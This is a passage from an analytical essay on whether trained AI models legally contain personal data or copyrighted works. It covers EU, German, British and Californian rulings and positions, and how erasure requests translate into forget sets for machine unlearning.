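max rᵢ, taken over everyone in the training data, is insignificant

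The result therefore depends on the most exposed person. A developer can't pass by showing that its model memorises little on average.

The means that count depend on cost, time, available technology, the other information a person might have, and access to the model. A model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Filters on outputs reduce the risk from queries, but they don't stop someone who has the parameters. Technological developments count too, so a model could lose its anonymity without any change to its parameters if someone invents a better method of extraction.

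The EDPB doesn't put a number on "insignificant", and the choice of number would matter. Suppose a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing Keane's home address. Someone who asks it ten times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the address. If users ask it a million times, the address will appear about 100 times. National authorities have to decide case by case which of these figures to use and how low it must be.

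They also have to decide whether they believe the developer. The EDPB suggests evidence for them to examine:

| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which sources the developer chose or excluded, whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data, and whether it considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data |
| Training method | Steps to stop the model from fitting individual examples too closely, and privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one person's data |
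| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain personal data through queries |
| Audits | Code reviews and theoretical analysis of the chosen measures |
| Attack tests | Attempts to make the model repeat training data, to reconstruct that data, and to infer who was in it or what they were like |
| Documentation | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who tested the model, when and with what results |

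No single item is conclusive, and passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. But the EDPB puts the burden of proof on the controller. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it can find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The authority therefore doesn't have to extract anyone's data to reject a claim that a model is anonymous.

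The test decides whether the GDPR applies to a model, but it doesn't identify what the controller must erase. Suppose a model can recite a dentist's private letter but holds nothing about Keane. The model isn't anonymous, and Keane can send the developer a request, but the developer has nothing to remove. It would have to search the model for her data before it could tell her that. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, the French authority, CNIL, requires controllers to check the model as well as the training set, but considers that they generally can't identify a particular person in a model today. A controller that demonstrates that it can't do so may be able to refuse the request. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that reading this exception broadly would give controllers a dangerous loophole. Keane would then have a right that the Hamburg commissioner would deny her, but she might be little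 better off for it.

Anonymity also affects whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data but then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, provided that operating it involves no personal data. The earlier breach then shouldn't make later use unlawful. If personal data remains in the model, authorities have to assess whether the breach affects later use. A company that deploys someone else's model should have checked how the developer trained it.

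### California's wording

California's AB 1008 provides that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The state's privacy regulator could apply this wording by testing a system's outputs, without determining what its parameters record. A CPPA (2024) memo shows that the wording was already in the bill's version of 3 July 2024. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*.

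A coalition that included the industry association CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, calling its wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objecting that it didn't define AI systems. The missing definition matters because a system usually includes more than a model. If a developer adds a filter that blocks Keane's address in every answer, the system may no longer be capable of outputting the address, and for legal purposes the address would then no longer exist in that system. It would exist again if someone copied the parameters and ran them without the filter. The bill also sets no threshold for "capable", so the word could cover an output that a system would produce once in 10²¹ tries.

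The wording helps Californians less than it appears to, because the Act's limits on public information and on data from other sources still apply. The right to delete probably wouldn't cover Keane's newspaper interview, even if a chatbot could recite it.

### Passages, inferences and false statements

The three positions give different results depending on how a model came to produce a statement about someone.

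| Statement | Hamburg | EDPB | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorised passage about Keane | Personal data in the output only | Also in the model, if someone could obtain it by reasonable means | In the system if it can output the passage, but the right to delete may not apply |
| A correct inference about someone absent from the training data | Personal data in the output only | Personal data in the output only | In the system if it can output the inference, but the right to delete probably doesn't apply |
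| A false statement about someone in the training data | Personal data in the output only | Also in the model, if someone could obtain it by reasonable means | In the system if it can output the statement, but the right to delete may not apply |

Memorised passages are the hardest case for the Hamburg view. If a model outputs a paragraph about Keane's illness whenever someone types the first few words, deleting the paragraph from a chat log accomplishes little, because the next user who types those words will get it too. The EDPB's test works best here, since researchers can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given passage. The EDPB would presumably treat the risk from a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ as insignificant, even though researchers can detect its trace in the parameters. A short fact such as a blood type is more exposed, because someone with the parameters could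 compare the model's probabilities for all eight common types without knowing the answer beforehand.

Under the EDPB's test, whether an inference about a person counts against a model's anonymity depends on whether the training data included data about that person. Suppose a user pastes in some anonymous forum posts and the model correctly infers that the writer is a nurse in Leeds. If the training data included nothing about the writer, the inference is personal data in the output but doesn't count against the model's anonymity. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to make inferences about people other than those in the training data. But if the training data included some of the writer's other posts, and someone can get the model to infer the same fact from what it learned from those posts, the inference does count. The EDPB expressly includes personal data that is "accurate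 or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)".

This boundary makes sense for a duty to erase, because in the nurse's case the model holds nothing about the writer that a developer could remove. The Hamburg view leads to the same result more simply, because it applies the law to the output, however the system produced it. Read literally, California's wording goes further, since the system can output the inference, but the business probably hasn't collected that inference from the writer.

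False statements about a person are still personal data. The GDPR's definition doesn't require information to be true, and the right to correct inaccurate data would be pointless if such data fell outside the law. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The man had no criminal record, but the story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

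The Hamburg commissioner discusses a similar example, in which a person enters their name into a chatbot and gets false information. For at least the input and output, they can demand correction and, where the legal conditions are met, erasure. But the commissioner holds that the GDPR's accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model itself. Correcting one answer doesn't make the model less likely to give the next user the same false information, unless the company adds a filter or retrains the model.

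Treating the model as a store of personal data doesn't necessarily help either. If ChatGPT gives a different wrong birthday for someone each time, it may have no particular date stored for that person and instead generate a plausible one. Deleting every document about the person and retraining from scratch would leave the model with even less information, and it might well keep producing wrong dates. To stop the error, OpenAI would have to train the model on the right date, train it to decline such questions or filter its answers. The remedy may therefore require the company to add personal data, or to keep it in a filter, even though the complainant wants something removed.

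A false statement can also come from a false source. If a newspaper wrongly reported that Keane had gone to prison and a model repeats the claim, deleting the article from the training set and retraining could remove the claim. Someone who sees only the chatbot's answer usually can't tell whether the model learned a falsehood or made it up. The Norwegian story apparently mixed true and invented details within a few sentences. A request to "erase what the model says about me" could therefore require removing some information and adding other information.

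### Who has to be able to identify the person

The EU Court of Justice hasn't ruled on whether a model contains personal data, but its judgment of September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* bears on the question. The court's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the case. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about the transfer to Deloitte. The SRB challenged the finding.

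The Court held that the same comments could be personal data for the SRB, which could match codes to authors, but not for Deloitte. Lawyers call this the "relative" approach, as does the 2026 case note *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*. The judgment's text, in the legal database Lexploria, treats the comments as non-personal for Deloitte only if Deloitte can neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.

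The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets its definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's. For AI, the judgment matters most when a model's output doesn't name the person. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records in which codes replace names, and the model can reproduce some of the records. Those records are personal data for the hospital, which holds the list of codes. A software company that runs the model without the list might be in Deloitte's position, and would then have no personal data to erase. The relative approach helps the company much less if the model has memorised a sentence that contains Keane's full name.

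Publishing the model could change whether it counts as personal data for the hospital, as well as for others. The Court repeated its earlier holding that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes it available to others who have reasonable means of identifying the person. The data is then personal for those recipients and, indirectly, for the controller. A developer that lets anyone download its parameters therefore can't rely only on its own inability to identify people.

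Both sides of the dispute about models can cite the judgment. It confirms that a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, which is the rule the Hamburg commissioner used to discount extraction. The EDPB takes its standard of an "insignificant" likelihood from the same line of cases. The two sides disagree partly about how difficult extraction is, which researchers can test. They also disagree about whether the parameters contain information that relates to anyone, and here the judgment is less helpful to Hamburg. The Court repeated that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that content alone can be enough.

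The Court added that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. If a model has memorised an online review in which Keane criticises her apprentice, the review is about both of them. A request from either could lead to the removal of the other's data.

The judgment doesn't settle whose perspective determines whether data is personal when someone requests erasure. For the duty to inform people, the Court judged this from the controller's position when it collected the data, before any transfer to Deloitte. Article 17 also places the duty to erase on the controller, but a request may come years after collection, when several companies with different information hold the model. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

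### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus reforms. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that couldn't reasonably identify the person, even if someone else could. Nor would it become personal data for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. A developer that released a model trained on coded records could have relied on that second rule, whereas under *EDPS v SRB* it has to consider what recipients can do.

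The member states rejected the proposed change to the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they had opposed it since February 2026, and that the EDPB and the EDPS had objected to its effect on pseudonymised data. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing definition therefore remained in place in late 2026, and the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB remained unresolved.

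The member states also approved a part of the package that could weaken erasure without changing the definition, a new article on processing personal data "in the context of AI". noyb's statement in *AI* (2026) describes it as a general presumption that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using the data. That is a critic's reading, and the Council's text refers to people's existing right to object. But if that reading is right, Keane would find it harder to obtain erasure by arguing that a developer had trained its model on her data unlawfully. She could still object, but the developer could answer that it had an overriding reason to continue.

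## When does a model contain a copyrighted work?

The newspaper that interviewed Maria Keane has its own claim against the developer. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so the newspaper can't object to the model holding the fact that Keane was born in Cork, but it can object to a copy of the article's wording. If the parameters count as a copy, a court can make orders about the model itself. Otherwise, the newspaper has a claim only over the training files and any outputs that repeat the article.

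Courts in Munich and London have ruled on the question in three cases.

| Case | Works in dispute | Evidence that the model contained them | Finding on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, 4 November 2025 | Photographs | None, because Getty didn't allege it | Not an infringing copy |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, 11 November 2025 | Song lyrics | ChatGPT gave large parts of them word for word when asked simply | Contains copies |
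| GEMA v Suno, Munich, 31 July 2026 | Six compositions, without lyrics | Generated songs had the same melodies, in one case after 176 identical prompts | Contains copies |

### Lyrics and melodies

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, argued in its first case that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics by nine well-known German authors. OpenAI answered that its parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set and don't store any particular text. The court held that it could "remain open how memorization works in detail", because the model reproducibly contained the lyrics either way (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

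The court inferred this by comparing the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers to simple requests. It considered the songs too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", and a copy still counts if people need technical aids to perceive the work, as they need a player for a vinyl record. It made no difference to the judges that the model represents the words as probabilities.

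The case against Suno, whose program turns a short text prompt into a song, tested how far this reasoning extends. GEMA's claim covered only the music of six compositions, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, Suno downloaded millions of recordings from YouTube for training, converted them into numerical tokens and rounded the values to save space. The rounding destroys fine detail, so the finished model can't contain the recordings themselves.

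The court held that a model memorises a work when its parameters incorporate at least part of the content, beyond the patterns that training normally extracts, even if the copy isn't exact. The test depends on which content they incorporate, not how much. This standard was looser than the one in the OpenAI case, where the same chamber had described the lyrics as completely incorporated.

To gather evidence, GEMA gave Suno a song's lyrics and title and a style tag, with no instructions on melody, harmony or rhythm, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. One matching output per composition was enough for the court. The lyrics limit where the stresses fall, but they fit many tunes, so if Suno produced the original tune, that tune must have come from the model. The experiment could not show whether the model also contained the lyrics, because the prompts included them.

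Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results with 338 prompts. The court replied that repeating a prompt doesn't steer a model, since the input, the parameters and the probabilities stay the same. That is correct, but repetition also makes an accidental match more likely. If one generated tune in 500 resembled a particular song by accident, 176 tries would produce at least one accidental match about 30% of the time. Researchers could check for this with a control group like the one Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used for text. They would enter the lyrics of songs released after the model's training and count how often the original tunes came out.

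The court relied on its own comparison of the songs and on Suno's failure to offer another explanation, and it refused to appoint an expert. It was probably right about these six songs, which are famous and very likely appeared in the training data many times. Accidental matches for all six are hard to believe. The same evidence would be much weaker for an obscure song with a simple tune.

The court compared the model with two kinds of file to explain how numbers can be a copy. In a progressive JPEG, the information about any one part of the picture sits in many places in the file. An MP3 leaves out sounds that people can't hear. Neither feature stops a file from being a copy, so the court saw no reason for either to protect Suno.

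The comparison is less helpful for erasure. A JPEG usually holds one picture, so deleting the file doesn't damage any others. Whatever Suno's model holds of "Daddy Cool" is in the same numbers that produce every other song. Suno argued that a reproduction needs a stable, addressable place in storage. The court considered this condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters. An engineer would agree that the parameters are stable, but couldn't say where in them a song is stored.

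Only one of GEMA's claims depended on how often a melody came out. It relied on authors' right to decide whether to make a work available for people to access whenever they choose. The claim failed because a user who may need 176 tries doesn't have that kind of access. The court found instead that Suno had infringed a broader right of communication to the public, because it held the memorised songs ready for retrieval whether or not anyone retrieved them. The reproduction claim didn't depend on reliable playback either.

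The court prohibited Suno from copying the six compositions for training in the United States, reproducing them in the model on German servers, offering that model to the public, and generating the infringing outputs. It left open whether the order covers versions of Suno after v3.5 and v4. The order identifies songs, and Suno has to work out what to do to the model. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, considers such remedies difficult in practice because memorised content technically cannot be removed selectively. Suno could presumably comply with the part about the model by licensing the songs, retraining without them or taking the model off German servers.

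Both rulings come from a court of first instance. Taylor Wessing thought an appeal was likely in the OpenAI case. Conventus Law thought one was also likely in the Suno case, and expected the dispute to centre on the US training, the standard for memorisation and the 176 prompts.

### Getty's different argument

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London seemed to reach the opposite result. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. British law counts an imported article as an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was such an article because training it abroad had involved copying Getty's photographs. It didn't argue that the finished parameters contained any of them.

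The judge rejected this because "an infringing copy must be a copy". In *Sony v Ball*, an earlier case about computer games, a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. The judge accepted that intangible storage, such as the cloud, can hold a copy. But to be an infringing copy, an article must have contained a copy at some point, and on the evidence Stable Diffusion never had. The judge also accepted that models can memorise images, such as watermarks that appear very often in the training data, but saw no evidence that this model had memorised any of Getty's works.

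The London ruling is therefore weak support for the view that parameters can never be a copy. Taylor Wessing consider the two courts' approaches comparable and attribute the different results to proof. That is largely right, but the courts may still differ on one point. The London judge accepted the experts' account that such models learn the statistics of patterns and don't store images. The Munich court treated that distinction as irrelevant if someone could extract the work from the model. If a claimant shows that Stable Diffusion can reproduce a particular photograph, a British court will have to decide whether statistics that detailed amount to storage. In December 2025 the High Court let Getty appeal the point about imported articles, so that part of the ruling may not stand.

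The London judge noted that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the model only 3.44 gigabytes. In Munich, Suno said that its model's parameters couldn't hold even 1% of its training data. These are good reasons to reject a claim that a model stores all its training data, but GEMA claimed only that Suno's model stored six songs out of millions.

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025), a critique of the OpenAI ruling, makes a similar argument. It cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters, and takes this to suggest that models can't store entire works verbatim. But the lyrics of a song take up perhaps two kilobytes, so 450 megabytes could hold the lyrics of more than 200,000 songs.

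### Analysis and memorisation

Even if the parameters are a copy, the developer may have a defence. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they have lawful access to unless the rightholder has opted out. The law defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". Under the Munich court's ruling, developers may extract grammar, common phrases and relationships between meanings, because that is analysis. The exception doesn't cover a memorised song, which goes beyond analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), an opinion piece, reads the ruling as allowing developers to train on protected works provided that memorisation doesn't result.

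Developers may be unable to meet that condition, because nobody can say in general when memorisation will occur. The court in the Suno case concluded that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all.

Okoń objects that treating memorisation as infringement undermines the exception and favours closed models over open ones. A company that publishes its parameters gives everyone a possibly infringing copy and the means to prove infringement, while a company that keeps them on its own servers can at least filter the outputs. The court answered that the exception gives authors no payment, so extending it to memorised works would leave them unprotected, and that the provider must bear the risk of memorisation. The distinction between analysing a song and memorising it is reasonable, but the results of both are in the same parameters,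 so a developer can tell them apart only by testing whether the model reproduces the song.

Wyczik proposes a second defence, which is that EU law also permits the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". Wyczik argues that a model's purpose is to generalise, so rare and unintended memorisation might qualify. The Munich court had rejected this defence because it held that the larger material must itself be a work. Wyczik replies that the directive's wording is not "other work" in English, French or German. This is a fair point about the wording, but memorisation is harder to call incidental when a developer knows that models tend to memorise famous songs and trains on them anyway.

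The EU Court of Justice may settle part of the dispute in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian operator of news websites accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had urged caution, and the abstract of its comment on the case describes the referral as factually murky. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

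According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. But he advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and the right that the company relies on covers only online uses, which don't include training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he discusses training anyway, but warns that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional. His passage on "the trained model in itself" belongs to this hypothetical part, so the Court could follow his advice completely without deciding whether parameters are a copy. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reports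 that the judgment is expected in about six months. Advocates general's opinions don't bind the Court, though it usually follows them.

Szpunar regards the chatbot's answers as the real issue. Gemini can fetch an article from the web while it composes an answer. Anyone may repeat the article's facts, but the publisher's rights apply if the chatbot reached the article by bypassing a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

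The company's own example probably fails this test. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included a 25-metre pool and public criticism of the project, neither of which was in the article. The company also relies on a special right for press publishers rather than copyright in its articles, which further limits what the case can settle about copyright.

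### How easily the work must come out

No American court has decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper point out that US judges have rejected the broader claim that a model infringes copyright just because its developer trained it on a work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, the judge considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market for their books. An expert who used prompts designed to extract the books' text got no more than about fifty words and punctuation marks from any of Meta's models. The Munich court, which applied US law to Suno's training, also left open whether the parameters were a copy under that law.

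Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is "straightforward to extract that work in outputs". The statute defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, but courts have never had to apply this definition to an object that might or might not produce the work when someone tries. Nobody can look up a novel in a model's parameters, so extraction is the only way to perceive it there. It is therefore natural for a court to consider how easy extraction is.

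Under this approach, the answer depends on the work. Llama 3.1 70B would contain the first Harry Potter book, but probably not *Sandman Slim*. An author would need to show that the model had memorised their own book, and a developer couldn't win by showing that its model memorises little on average.

Lemley and Cooper say this is the most likely result under current law, but they call it "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changing the law. Lemley has represented developers in several of the American cases, including *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

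One difficulty with the approach is that extraction is easier for some people than others. The long prompts used to extract most of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B came from the novel itself, so only someone who already had the text could use them.

A second difficulty matters more for a duty to erase. If a filter stopped extraction from being straightforward, the model would no longer legally contain a copy, even though its parameters had not changed, so suppression would count as removal. California's definition of personal information has the same problem.

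The Suno case shows how much depends on whether a court counts one user's tries or all users' tries. Someone who has to enter the same prompt 176 times to hear a melody would probably not call that straightforward. But Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. If 10,000 of them entered such a prompt once, and it worked once in 176 tries, about 57 would hear the melody. The Munich court counted across users and held that the outputs reached a public even at that rate. To comply with a functional test, a developer would have to know which count the court meant.

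Wyczik suggests that a copy exists only when people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium. This test might exclude passages that only a determined researcher could extract, but it probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, since asking a chatbot for song lyrics is a normal use of it. Wyczik concedes that the test doesn't fully solve the problem.

Wyczik's complaint about evidence is more persuasive. The Munich judges relied partly on fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, and Wyczik wants courts to demand statistical proof. That proof could include how often extraction succeeds, how long the extracted passages are and what probabilities the model assigns to them, all of which researchers can already measure. Wyczik would also have courts assess economic harm, which is relevant to damages and to some defences but not to whether the model contains a copy.

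### Similarity and expression

A program can easily check whether an output contains a given paragraph, but copyright covers more than paragraphs. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant copied protected expression and that the result is substantially similar to the original. Under EU law, the test is whether creative elements of the original are recognisable in the later work. The Munich court found that the two tests gave the same result for Suno.

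The court applied them by comparing the songs note by note from the perspective of an average listener. It didn't appoint an expert because the judges considered themselves average listeners. In "Atemlos durch die Nacht", they found that the output had taken both the melody and the way the composition builds up.

To put this in computable terms, a developer would need a rule such as

output y infringes work w if s(y, w) ≥ τ

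where s is a similarity score and τ is a threshold. Programs can calculate many such scores, including the longest run of shared words. The difficulty is finding a score and a threshold that match what judges decide.

The length of a passage is a poor guide to whether copyright protects it. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about newspaper cuttings, the EU Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own creativity. A much longer passage may be free to use because it is a list of facts or a quotation from an old book. A program that only compared Phi 4's output with *We Were Eight Years in Power* would count the lines the book quotes from the King James Bible as copied from Ta-Nehisi Coates. To avoid this mistake, the program would need data on where every part of the book came from.

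Changes that listeners hardly notice can also make a score unreliable. The notes C, D, E and the notes G, A, B have no pitch in common, but both sequences rise two semitones at each step, so most people hear the same tune in a different key. A programmer can fix this by comparing intervals instead of pitches, but another imitation might keep the intervals and change the rhythm, or keep both and add ornaments. Each fix requires deciding which features make the tune what it is, which is largely what the judges had to decide about the six songs.

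The line between expression and idea is harder still to draw. In the American case *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued the makers of a film whose story resembled her play about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry. Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe any play more and more generally by leaving out incidents, until perhaps only its title remains. At some point the description stops being the author's expression and becomes an idea that anyone may use. Hand thought that nobody had ever been able to fix that boundary and nobody ever could. The playwright lost because the film shared little with her play beyond the general theme and stock characters.

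A similarity score has to compare works at some level of description. A score that compares exact words will miss a novel that copies another scene by scene in new language, while one that compares plots will flag two independent stories about feuding families. Courts choose the level after seeing both works, and the right level for a detective novel may be wrong for a phone directory or a photograph. A program trained on past judgments might predict many results correctly, but it would be estimating what a court would do, and its errors would matter most in the disputes that reach court.

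A court compares one work with particular outputs, but a developer who had to erase that work would have to consider everything the model could produce. Lemley and Cooper note that American judges have allowed claims to proceed over outputs that were allegedly substantially similar to the claimants' works. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, however, the judge dismissed the claim that every output of a model infringes, so someone has to identify the outputs that do. An infringing output needn't match any training example. It could be a new picture of Mickey Mouse in a pose that no artist ever drew.

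Szpunar's test for chatbot answers doesn't avoid the problem, because whether a reader still needs the original article depends partly on why they wanted it. A two-sentence summary of the Keane interview might satisfy someone who only wants to know where Keane was born, but be useless to someone who enjoys the reporter's writing. A developer could promise that no answer will ever contain more than 20 consecutive words of the interview, and an inspector could test that. But the promise wouldn't stop the model from retelling the whole interview in the reporter's order, with the same jokes and comparisons in slightly different words.

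## How does a request become a list of things to remove?

If Maria Keane writes to a developer, she will probably ask it to delete everything about her. Every unlearning method needs a forget set, so somebody has to compile one before the method can start. Yamashita and colleagues describe unlearning as two steps, identifying the data to target and then applying a method to it. They note that researchers have worked mainly on the second step.

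To compile the forget set, the developer has to find the material, decide which part of it concerns Keane, choose a unit for listing it (such as documents, passages or facts) and decide what must stay. Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions that bear on what must stay, but it contains no instructions for the other three steps.

### What a claimant can specify

A request is easy to turn into a list when the data is already sorted by person. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) deals with tasks such as guessing age groups from faces, where every training item is labelled with the person it shows. A request to forget person 212 then covers every item labelled 212. Search engines also have a convenient unit, the web address. Staufer explains that a European who wants Google to delist a page submits its address. The request covers only searches that contain the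 person's name, and the page itself stays online.

Requests to AI assistants that remember their users can be just as definite. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), one test user asks an assistant to delete all financial information, which covers exactly four facts in that user's profile. Other test requests name a single fact, two facts, or a conclusion drawn from other facts, such as how long the user has lived at an address. Ordinary people might well word their requests this way, without mentioning any document.

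Text from the web carries no such labels. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator CNIL accepts that a developer usually doesn't need to know who appears in its training data, and doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer requests. Claimants can help identify their data by supplying web addresses, a username, a picture, or prompts that make the model reveal it. Keane therefore has to do much of the searching herself. She can list only the pages she knows about, and to claim posts she wrote under a username, she has to tell the company the username is hers.

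*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and finds that the usual target for removal is a text sequence, such as a paragraph or a question with its answer. A growing number of papers target an entity, such as a person or a book, but researchers usually convert the entity into text sequences by constructing a set of passages about it. Yamashita and colleagues instead target a concept, their term for an entity's full set of triples.

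Keane can specify a text sequence by copying out the paragraph, if she has it. She can easily name an entity, since she is the entity, but someone else then decides which passages represent her. She can also write true facts about herself as triples, but she can't tell which ones the model has learned.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, separate requests about particular statements from requests about a whole domain, such as Harry Potter. For both, they define an ideal forget set that goes beyond the training data:

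ideal forget set = matching training texts + all other texts with equivalent meaning

They count both paraphrases and logical consequences as equivalent. This comes close to what Keane wants, because she wouldn't be satisfied if the model revealed her birthplace in new words. But the set of equivalents has no clear end, since "Keane was born in Cork" implies that she was born in Ireland and that she wasn't born in Paris. The definition of a domain also relies on a function that assigns each text to one domain, although domains overlap, as Keane's and her apprentice's do.

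### Sixty documents about one locksmith

The numbers in the following case are invented. Suppose a developer's training set contains 60 documents that name Maria Keane the locksmith.

| Kind of document | Number | Distinct texts | Also about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own posts | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| News reports | 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Court records | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Directory pages | 20 | 8 | 15 |
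| Total | 60 | 32 | 45 |

Eleven of the news reports are copies of the same interview. Another 8 documents are about Keane but don't name her: 5 posts under a username, and 3 articles that refer to "the town's only locksmith". That makes 68 documents about her. The training set also has 19 documents about a different Maria Keane, a swimmer.

The 68 documents contain 40 facts about the locksmith, and the model has learned 12 of them. It also consistently outputs two false statements about her. The developer could compile at least three forget sets.

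| Forget set | Size | What it misses | What it wrongly takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that Keane supplied | 18 documents | 50 documents, including 10 copies of the interview and all the court records | Information about other people in 8 documents |
| Documents that contain "Maria Keane" | 75 documents | 12 documents: the 8 that don't name her and 4 that have "M. Keane" or a misspelling | 19 documents about the swimmer, and information about other people in 41 more |
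| All true facts about Keane | 40 facts | The wording of the interview, and the two false statements | 28 facts that the model never learned, and 9 that are also about other people |

All the documents Keane supplied are about her, but they make up only 26% of the documents about her. The name search finds 82%, but a quarter of its results are about the swimmer. CNIL recommends telling claimants in advance which details would distinguish them from people with the same name. Adding "locksmith" to the search would exclude most of the documents about the swimmer, but also any court record that doesn't mention Keane's trade.

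Missing the copies matters most for the forget set Keane supplied, because a retrained model would probably learn the same passages from the ten remaining copies of the interview.

A search for exact copies of a passage finds only some of the training text that helps a model reproduce it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, some overlapped with shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When they also deleted text that shared only shorter fragments with the passages, the figure dropped to about 1%.

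The 40% may overstate the problem for a newspaper interview. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small open model, many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. The stricter deletion also removes text about other people, and it removes more when a shorter fragment is enough to trigger it.

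### Listing facts instead of documents

A list of facts avoids the problem of copies, since it doesn't matter how many documents state that Keane was born in Cork. But the list works badly if it doesn't match what the model has learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested this with invented authors, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They used 15 questions for each of 20 authors. Five were about facts that the model had learned and the request covered, five were about facts that it had learned but the request didn't cover, and five were about facts that it had never seen.

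The researchers used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by moving the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. The effect of one small step on any other set of questions D is approximately

change in loss on D ≈ η · (g_F · g_D)

Here η is the step size, and g_F and g_D are the lists of slopes for the forget set and for D. The product g_F · g_D multiplies matching slopes and adds up the results. If this product is large and positive, the step also damages the answers to D.

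After 60 steps, the model's probability score for the requested answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The score for learned facts the request had left out was 0.624, about the same as the 0.658 for facts about unrelated authors. Making the model forget some facts about a person therefore had no specific effect on the rest. If Keane lists her phone number but forgets to list her address, the model will probably keep the address.

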